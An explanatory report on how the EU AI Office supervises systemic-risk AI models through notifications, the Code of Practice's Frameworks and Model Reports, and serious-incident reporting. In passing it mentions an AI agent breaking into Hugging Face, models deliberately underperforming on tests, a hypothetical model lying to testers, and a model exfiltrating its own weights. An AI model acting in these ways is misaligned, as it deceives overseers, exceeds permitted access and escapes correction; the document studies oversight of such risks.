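# How the EU AI Office supervises systemic-risk AI models through mandated reports

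## Who is supervised, by whom, and from when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the large models that many of these products run on and sets extra duties for the companies that provide the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these companies through its AI Office. They must notify the AI Office of such a model and report serious incidents to it. Most have also agreed to send it documents on how they test their models and limit risks.

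The AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency, and any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes these definitions. An order or a fine is therefore legally the Commission's, whoever prepared it.

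### Why one EU body supervises the models

National authorities enforce most of the Act. Each member state names a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems once they are on sale and can fine the companies responsible (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, European Parliament's research service, 2026). The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The official reason, given in *Recital 162* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, is to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies".

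A more practical argument for central supervision is that one model can be built into products in all 27 member states. Without a central supervisor, 27 authorities would each need people able to examine it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares the arrangement with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, where enforcement through national authorities has been slow and uneven. National implementation of the AI Act has started similarly. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points, but Marcelin found that the Commission's list of contact points covered eight countries in March 2026.

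The AI Office also enforces some of the Act's rules for products whose maker developed the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when they need that for their own work.

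Even with supervision centralised, the AI Office needs a way to get information about the models. Companies, many of them outside the EU, train them and are the first to know the facts that matter for safety (how much computation went into a model, how it behaved in testing, how it failed). Christoph treats the power to demand information as the foundation of the whole enforcement scheme, because without reliable information the AI Office cannot judge whether a provider is meeting its duties. The AI Office also runs a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel for businesses that build on someone else's model, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send it warnings. But these channels depend on someone outside the company's management noticing a problem.

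Outsiders can know little about incidents involving AI models. In July 2026, for example, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, later complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

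### Which models and which companies

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. Companies can't easily check their own models against that definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. Under this rule, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a broadly capable model qualifies even if it is below the threshold. The guidelines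 do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the models. In its August 2026 notice, the European Commission listed the risks it has in mind: cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

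The Act uses training computation as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which nobody can measure directly. *Article 51* (European Commission online edition) presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by the amount of training data, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need about a hundred times the computation.

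A computation threshold is useful because a company can estimate the figure from its own plans, before anyone has tested the finished model. But computation does not always match capability, and the guidelines call it "an imperfect proxy". To correct for this, the Act allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission must also amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary.

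*Article 52*, from the same European Commission edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. Notice can therefore fall due during training, well before release. The provider may argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model keeps its classification if the Commission finds the arguments too weak.

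On paper, a company cannot avoid supervision by staying silent, because the Commission may designate a model that it learns about by other means. It may also designate one after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

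These duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, for money or for free. They apply wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of business. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes access through a programming interface, downloads, cloud services and integration into an app. It also includes internal use if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

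The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but it is unclear whether that exemption or the Commission's reading of internal use applies to a model that a company keeps in-house to write the code of its commercial products. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a developer that sells its model only outside the EU if a second company then builds the model into a product for European customers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, thinks Chapter V could well apply to the developer in that case, but notes that this has yet to be confirmed in practice.

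### Four duties, and only one report

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out in full:

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave, and must document that testing.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, its release or its use.
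- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures.
- It must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

These duties add to those Article 53 places on every provider of a general-purpose model, mainly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

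Of the four duties in Article 55, only the one on serious incidents requires a provider to send the AI Office something without being asked. Article 52 separately requires a notification. Article 55 also requires testing and risk assessment, but it lets a provider keep the results to itself until someone asks for them. The regular flow of safety documents comes from the Code of Practice.

### The Code of Practice

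Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its first two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for the few with systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs the third chapter agrees to give the AI Office a Framework, its standing document on how it handles systemic risk, and a Model Report on each model.

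Article 55(2) lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is published. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Meeting a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance with the duties it covers, but following the Code does not, as the Future of Life Institute points out. The Commission has promised that its enforcement will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the Code, and that it will extend them "increased trust".

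The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and many smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. The Safety and Security chapter matters only for the handful of companies at the frontier, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of coverage. Most of the frontier companies have signed, but Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list.

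Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign the Code by the time the Commission released the first signatories' names. Meta still had not signed a year later, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the company was declining because the Code created legal uncertainty for model developers and its measures went far beyond the scope of the Act. The second complaint has some merit, at least on paperwork, because Article 55 never mentions a Framework or a Model Report. But the Act does require the evaluation and risk assessment that those documents describe, so a company that does this work properly will already have most of the content.

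xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a middle course. On 31 July 2025 it announced that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter only, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) recorded. Its statement supported AI safety but called other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an over-reach. For systemic risk, then, xAI has made the same commitments as OpenAI or Google, and it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright some other way.

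Article 55(2) calls that other way "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses it case by case. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* ask non-signatories to file a report on how they intend to comply, through the same secure platform that signatories use for their Frameworks and Model Reports. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the guidelines also warn non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to models. That warning had little effect in the first year, because the Commission's formal power to make such requests had not yet taken effect.

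### When the duties and the powers began

The providers' duties began to apply a year before the Commission's supervisory powers because Article 113 sets different dates for different parts of the Act. The default date is 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* lists the exceptions, which include Chapter V, on the providers' duties, and Chapter XII, on penalties. Both applied from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's supervisory powers are in Articles 88 to 94, which are part of Chapter IX. That chapter is not among the exceptions, so the powers apply from the default date.

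| Provisions | Subject | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 51 and 52 | Classification, notification, designation | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 53 to 55 | Providers' duties, for models new to the market | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 78 | Confidentiality of what providers hand over | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 88 to 94 | Requests for information, model evaluations, qualified alerts, measures | 2 August 2026 |
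| Article 101 | Fines | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 53 to 55 | Providers' duties, for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |

The AI Act explicitly postpones fines, but the later start of the investigative powers can only be inferred from what the Act leaves out. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* argues for this later start, contrary to what the firm described as widespread reports that the powers would begin in August 2025. The Commission's timetable is consistent with the firm's reading. From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Office therefore could not fine a provider, formally demand documents or require access to a model. Providers already had to keep technical documentation ready in case the AI Office asked for it, but the AI Office did not yet have a procedure to make such a request legally binding.

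The Commission did have one formal power in that first year, the power to designate systemic-risk models. Designation falls under Chapter V, so on the wording of Article 113 the Commission could use it on its own initiative from August 2025. It could not yet designate a model following a scientific panel alert, because that route depends on Article 90.

The AI Office had no formal powers during the first year, so it relied on talking to providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says it received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges about how they assess and mitigate risk. It calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and expects to continue or intensify them, using formal powers only when dialogue is not enough. A provider that gave an answer with little detail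 during that year faced no binding order and, at that point, no fine.

The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms.

The last date in the table applies to individual models, not to companies. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, so the duties applied to it at once. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before the cut-off, so it has until August 2027 to comply for that model. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises providers to work out each model's position separately and to document the basis for it.

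## The safety and security documents that providers send

The Framework that a signatory sends the AI Office covers all the company's models, while each Model Report applies the Framework's methods to one model and gives the company's reasons for releasing it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the rules on contents and deadlines. Its safety chapter has ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered measures.

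*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the EU has the most detailed rules for models of any jurisdiction in its sample, but that the detailed rules bind only signatories. It also notes that the Digital Omnibus deleted the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which might have required non-signatories to send these documents too.

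### The Framework

Most of a Framework depends on its risk tiers, which are levels of capability at which a model becomes more dangerous. One tier for cyberattacks might be the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-defended software without human help. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can currently do, so the company has to describe the next level of danger before a model reaches it. The company must set tiers for four of the risks in the Commission's August 2026 notice: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

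The Framework outlines the safeguards the company would need at each tier. It also sets out the acceptance criteria, meaning how the company will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why that method is good enough. The decision must include a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users can get around safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has fixed the problem.

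The Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. It sets no maximum probability of a disaster and does not define the risk tiers itself. Two companies could therefore file complete Frameworks and still accept different levels of risk.

In its Framework, a company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, if the company explains its assumptions. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, forecasting was a main topic at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which the Commission set up for companies that signed the Code. The rest of the Framework is more procedural. It covers when the company will run lighter tests during training, whether governments or other outsiders influence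 its release decisions, who is responsible for risk, and how the company will update the Framework.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a Framework for a hypothetical developer. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code, but also on existing company policies and SB 53, California's frontier AI law. A company that operates in the EU and California could probably use much of the same text for both.

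The company must confirm its Framework, which means giving it all the internal approvals it needs, by four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model or two weeks before release, whichever comes first. It must then give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. A new provider's first Framework should therefore arrive at least a week or so before its model is released.

The Code requires the company to reassess the Framework every 12 months, counting from the model's release. The company must do so sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework no longer works or that staff are not following it. Such reasons could include a serious incident, a near miss, a planned change in how the company develops models, or a safeguard that has become less effective. The reassessment covers whether the Framework suits the company's models over the next 12 months and whether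 the company has followed it, including every departure and the reasons for each. If the company then changes the Framework, it must add a log of the changes and send the new version within five business days.

However, the Code does not commit the company to sending the reassessment itself. A company could record that it broke its own rules, decide that the rules were fine, and have no new Framework to send. The AI Office might then learn of the breach only by asking.

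### The Model Report

The Model Report must contain a detailed argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the company also describes how it decided to go ahead and names the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. These conditions are especially useful to a supervisor. For example, if a company writes that its argument assumes the model has no access to outside software, the AI Office knows to review the argument again when the company adds such access.

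The description of the model covers its architecture, training, capabilities and versions. It also covers how people use the model, including the company's own use of it to develop, oversee or test other models. The company must specify how it intends the model to behave, which topics the model should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything).

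The risk analysis explains how each risk could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity. The estimate can be a percentage with a cost in euros, but the Code also allows a single word such as "moderate". The company must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risks. It must also describe how it ran and scored each test and, where possible, how humans did on the same tasks.

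The provider must also explain how hard its testers tried to elicit the model's best performance. A model tested without tools, or with little computing time, can look much weaker than it would if a determined attacker used it. Testers must therefore at least match the effort that realistic attackers could make, and must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming.

The company attaches at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. If a model behaved badly in one attempt out of 20, five random samples would contain no bad attempt about 77% of the time (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77). With 100 samples, that chance falls below 1%. The Code partly makes up for this small minimum by requiring the company to include any run that materially affects its understanding of a risk, and to supply many more random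 samples if the AI Office asks.

Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The company attaches any available reports from these evaluators and explains why it chose them. It can skip outside testing if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty. Who counts as qualified and independent is still under discussion. The AI Office held a workshop on this question, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

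A company can also skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model can be one that has been through the Code's full risk assessment or one that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. In the second case, the AI Office may never have received a Model Report on the reference model, but the company must still know that model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

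The security part of the report describes which attackers the company aims to keep away from the model's parameters, and how. These must include at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company must include state-backed hackers only if it expects them to attack, given what its models can do. If it departs from the Code's list of security measures, it must show that its alternative achieves the same goal. These security requirements do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

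In the last part of the report, the company outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and what safeguards it intends to add. It must also report changes that could affect risk more widely, such as a much more efficient architecture or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

The company must send the report by the time it releases the model. It can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must immediately send an interim report with its argument for release and any such wider changes. It must update the report whenever something seriously weakens its argument for release. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the company will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly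 safe or safer for every risk.

### An example with dates

Suppose an invented company, Larch, is training its first large model in early 2027. It planned to stay below the threshold of 10^25 operations, but on Monday 1 March it decides to extend the training run and so knows that the model will pass that threshold. Larch has signed the Code, and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. Larch takes as long as the rules allow at every step.

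| Date | What Larch does | What the AI Office has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Decides to extend the training run | Nothing |
| 15 March | Notifies the Commission | Knowledge that the model exists and will pass the threshold |
| 12 April | Confirms its Framework | No new document |
| 19 April | Sends the Framework | Larch's tiers, acceptance criteria, planned safeguards and forecasts |
| 1 June | Releases the model and sends an interim Model Report | Larch's argument that the risks are acceptable |
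| 22 June | Sends the full Model Report | Test results, samples, outside evaluations, safeguards and security measures |
| 3 September | Confirms an updated Model Report for a new web-browsing tool | No new document |
| 6 September | Gives customers the tool | No new document |
| 10 September | Sends the updated report | Larch's analysis of the model with the tool |
| 10 March 2028 | Sends the next six-monthly update | New test results and plans |
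| 1 June 2028 | Completes its yearly check of the Framework | A new Framework, if Larch changes it |

The longest gap in the AI Office's knowledge runs from 19 April to 22 June. Larch must complete a full risk assessment before release. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for designing, running and analysing most evaluations, so Larch would probably have many of its results by mid-May. The AI Office would have Larch's conclusion but would not see most of the evidence behind it, including these results, until late June, three weeks after customers started using the model.

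Without the extension, the full report would be due on 1 June, the day of release. If Larch's own engineers started using the model in April, the Code would not require a Model Report then unless this internal use counted as placing the model on the market. The eventual report would have to describe the internal use.

The September update has a smaller version of the same gap. Larch must finish its analysis before customers get the browsing tool. But it has five business days after confirming the update to send the analysis to the AI Office, which could receive it four days after customers get the tool. The good-faith extension also covers updates, so the full version could arrive even later.

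After release, Larch must also monitor how people use the model and report serious incidents separately and much faster. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. In the example, the AI Office would get most of that information from the September and March updates.

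### What the AI Office can do with the documents

Missing evaluations are the easiest thing to find. Every signatory has to cover the same four risks, so a report with no testing for harmful manipulation, for example, is clearly incomplete. So is a report that has no outside evaluator and doesn't explain why. But the AI Office can't tell from the report alone whether the company skipped a test or left it out of the report, so its next step is to ask the company.

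The AI Office can also compare companies' filings. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. That is few enough for staff to read every filing. For example, if most companies expect to reach a dangerous level of cyber capability within a year and one expects it to take four years, the AI Office has good reason to ask about that company's assumptions.

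Outsiders already compare companies' published policies in this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares them with the Code's measures on release decisions and responsibilities. It lists policies from five of the eight companies it covers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The AI Office can make the same comparison using unredacted documents, but only for companies that file them.

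Test results are harder to compare than policies. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. If one company reports that its model beat graduate students on a laboratory planning task and another reports that its model failed to beat virologists on a different task, the AI Office cannot tell from those results which model is more dangerous. The paper also found that evaluations have mostly covered ordinary public releases and have covered other settings, such as trusted access programmes for selected users, less consistently.

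Comparing a company with its own past is probably more informative than comparing it with another company, because the AI Office does not have to translate between two sets of definitions. For example, if a company promises in its Framework to tightly limit who can use a model that reaches the second cyber tier, and a later Model Report puts a model in that tier, the AI Office can check whether the report lists those limits. It can also compare old forecasts with what happened, and the previous six-month plan with what the company built. If a company loosens a tier shortly before releasing a model that would have exceeded it, it has to record the change and the reason in the change log.

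The AI Office can ask for records that signatories keep but do not routinely send. These include a detailed description of the architecture and safeguards, which signatories must keep for at least ten years after release, and a record of their key decisions on risk.

### Commitment 8: from a vague promise to a checklist

Checks like these work best on specific commitments, but much of the Code is not specific. Signatories promise "appropriate" safeguards, resources and tiers. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which gives little guidance on what a particular case requires.

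Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, has the same problem. Measure 8.1 calls for clearly defined responsibilities at all levels of the organisation, and almost any company could claim to have those. But the measure goes on to describe an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be good enough:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
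- The executives who run research or products, where the risks arise, are responsible for managing them.
- At least one other executive, with no responsibility for research or products, supports and monitors that work.
- An internal auditor or similar person, with support from an audit function, gives the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

The AI Office can check much of this against the company's Framework, which must describe how the company allocates these responsibilities. If the executive who monitors risk also runs product development, the company does not qualify for the presumption. It may still comply in another way but would have to explain how. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as making one board member responsible for oversight.

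The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, explains how to interpret this commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. As is usual in EU law, it interprets the measure from the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose. It also compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses the results to draw up priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

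With a checklist, a company can find out before it files whether its arrangements are likely to pass, and the AI Office can ask every company the same questions. But the report is guidance, not law, and it came out almost 15 months after the duties began, so companies wrote their first Frameworks without it.

The approach also has limits, because a chart of responsibilities cannot show whether the risk executive ever prevails in a disagreement with the head of product. The rest of Commitment 8 is harder to turn into yes-or-no questions. Measure 8.2 requires appropriate staff, money, information and computing power for the people responsible for risk, but gives no amounts. Under Measure 8.3, the Code suggests signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff saying they are comfortable raising concerns in anonymous surveys, which the company would run itself.

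### What the documents cannot settle

The AI Office does not approve models before release. Larch could send a complete report on the day the model went on sale and still be on time, and the Code does not require it to wait for a reply. If the AI Office was not convinced by the report's argument, it would have to act against a model that people were already using.

The company also designs most of the tests described in the documents, runs them, draws the random samples and writes the conclusion. Outside evaluators offer some protection, but the company chooses them and gives them access. A Model Report can show that a company's reasoning is weak or inconsistent, but someone else has to test the model to find out whether the results are right.

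In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies shape a model's safety by choosing what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as choices. He proposes a public taxonomy to make them visible. This criticism seems partly too harsh on the Code, which requires signatories to justify their acceptance criteria and explain how they decided to release a model. But the Code does not specifically require them to explain why they stopped testing when they did, and the AI Office would have trouble rejecting a company's definition of acceptable risk when the Code does not provide one.

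Redaction is a smaller problem, because the company must give the AI Office the whole Model Report except for parts that national security laws require it to withhold. It cannot withhold anything from the AI Office to protect commercial secrets. For an American company, the national security exception could matter most in tests related to nuclear or biological weapons, which may involve classified information.

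The AI Office has to keep what it receives confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, and the Code applies that article to everything signatories send. Publishing a detailed account of a company's defences would help anyone trying to steal its model, and companies would probably write less frankly if their competitors could read the documents. But confidentiality also makes the AI Office hard to supervise, because outsiders could not easily find out if it received a poor report and did nothing.

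### What the public sees

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A Model Report's summary needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The public may therefore never see the sample outputs, the plans for the next six months or the conditions under which the company's argument would fail. The measure sets no publication date, and a model that counts as similarly safe or safer needs no public summary.

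A company can publish more than this. The Code allows it to file a Model Report by sending the AI Office a public link, in which case the public and the AI Office would read the same document. According to its *EU AI Act* help page, OpenAI publishes a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with the Code, and system cards, which describe its models and their safety testing. Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported on OpenAI's account of that alignment in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

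Outsiders can learn a fair amount from documents like these but cannot reliably infer what a company has filed. The Code does not require companies to mark where they removed something from a summary. If a system card contains no results for a particular risk, a reader cannot tell whether the company never ran the test or ran it and gave the results only to the AI Office.

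## The duty to report serious incidents

The AI Act itself requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents, whereas companies file Frameworks and Model Reports because they signed the Code. Under Article 55(1)(c), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay", relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. The reports go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days or list what a report must cover.

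### What counts as a serious incident

The definition is in Article 3(49). In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" which "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
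- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

These thresholds are uneven. A breach of fundamental-rights obligations does not have to be serious to count as a serious incident. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person may breach the EU's data protection rules on accuracy, and a model with hundreds of millions of users could do that often. By contrast, a power cut that engineers repair within a day is probably not "irreversible", so it would count only if it also led to one of the other harms. One death is enough for a serious incident, even if the incident is too small to pose a systemic risk.

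The word "indirectly" makes the definition much broader. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on how the same definition applies to high-risk AI systems. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes some of its examples, including one in which an AI system gets a medical analysis wrong and a clinician makes a harmful decision because of it. A human decision between the AI's output and the harm therefore does not break the causal link. The draft does not cover Article 55, but a model provider would have trouble arguing that the same words mean something much narrower there. The Act does not settle whether a model "led to" a death when it made only a small difference, for example if a poisoner asked a chatbot about a chemical but could have found the answer in any library.

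The definition also doesn't quite match the duty, because it concerns AI systems while Article 55 applies to providers of models, and the Act defines the two separately. This makes little difference in most incidents, because the harm reaches people through a product that is an AI system containing the model. But if a model did damage during training or an internal test, its provider could argue that the definition didn't apply because there was no AI system yet.

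There are two good replies to that argument. First, a model that can use software tools and act on a network already closely resembles what the Act defines as an AI system, a machine-based system whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. Second, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events for providers of general-purpose AI*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties on their own, so some doubt remains. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

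The definition clearly excludes near misses. If a model helps someone plan an attack on a power station but the police arrest the attacker the day before, none of the four harms has occurred. The definition also excludes bad behaviour that does no damage, so a provider that discovered its model had been lying to its testers for months would not have to report it under Article 55(1)(c).

### How signatories find and report incidents

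Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds the detail that Article 55 lacks, starting with how companies look for incidents. This matters because the Code's deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, so a company that didn't look might never have anything to report.

Signatories must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, and for companies that modify the model or build on it, to report incidents to the signatory or to the authorities. These users and companies will often learn of an incident first. For example, if a hospital's software gives dangerous advice, the hospital and the software company are likely to notice well before the developer of the underlying model.

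The time a company has for its first report depends on the harm:

| The model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

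Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the same range of 2 to 15 days. A company gets twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, so the limits do not follow the severity of the harm. This is probably because an attack or an infrastructure failure may still be spreading when the report arrives, while it can take time to work out what part a chatbot played in someone's death.

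The time limits apply to a company even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. But it could know about a blackout for weeks before anything connected the blackout to its model, and still report on time. The Code also allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

The Act itself doesn't set these time limits. A provider that has not signed the Code only has to report "without undue delay", although the AI Office would probably use the Code's limits as a guide to what that means.

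Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. Its final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is "resolved" once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company itself decides when it has done this, and it has some reason to decide early because the updates then stop. If several similar incidents happen close together, the company can cover them in one set of reports, provided it meets the deadlines for the earliest. It must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

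### Stolen weights and other security breaches

The Code's five-day limit applies to cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). These breaches include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers both access to the weights and their transfer out of secure storage, whether by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. It would therefore include an intruder opening the files without copying them, or a model copying itself to an outside server.

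Speed matters because the theft of a model is nearly impossible to undo. The thief can remove the safeguards and run the model anywhere, and the provider can no longer close an account or install a fix.

But it is not entirely clear that theft alone triggers a report. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts major breaches such as weight theft as serious incidents in their own right, which is the natural way to read the Code's list of deadlines. However, the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over any competing interpretation, and the Act defines a serious incident by its four harms. On a strict reading, the five-day limit would apply only to breaches that also cause one of those harms.

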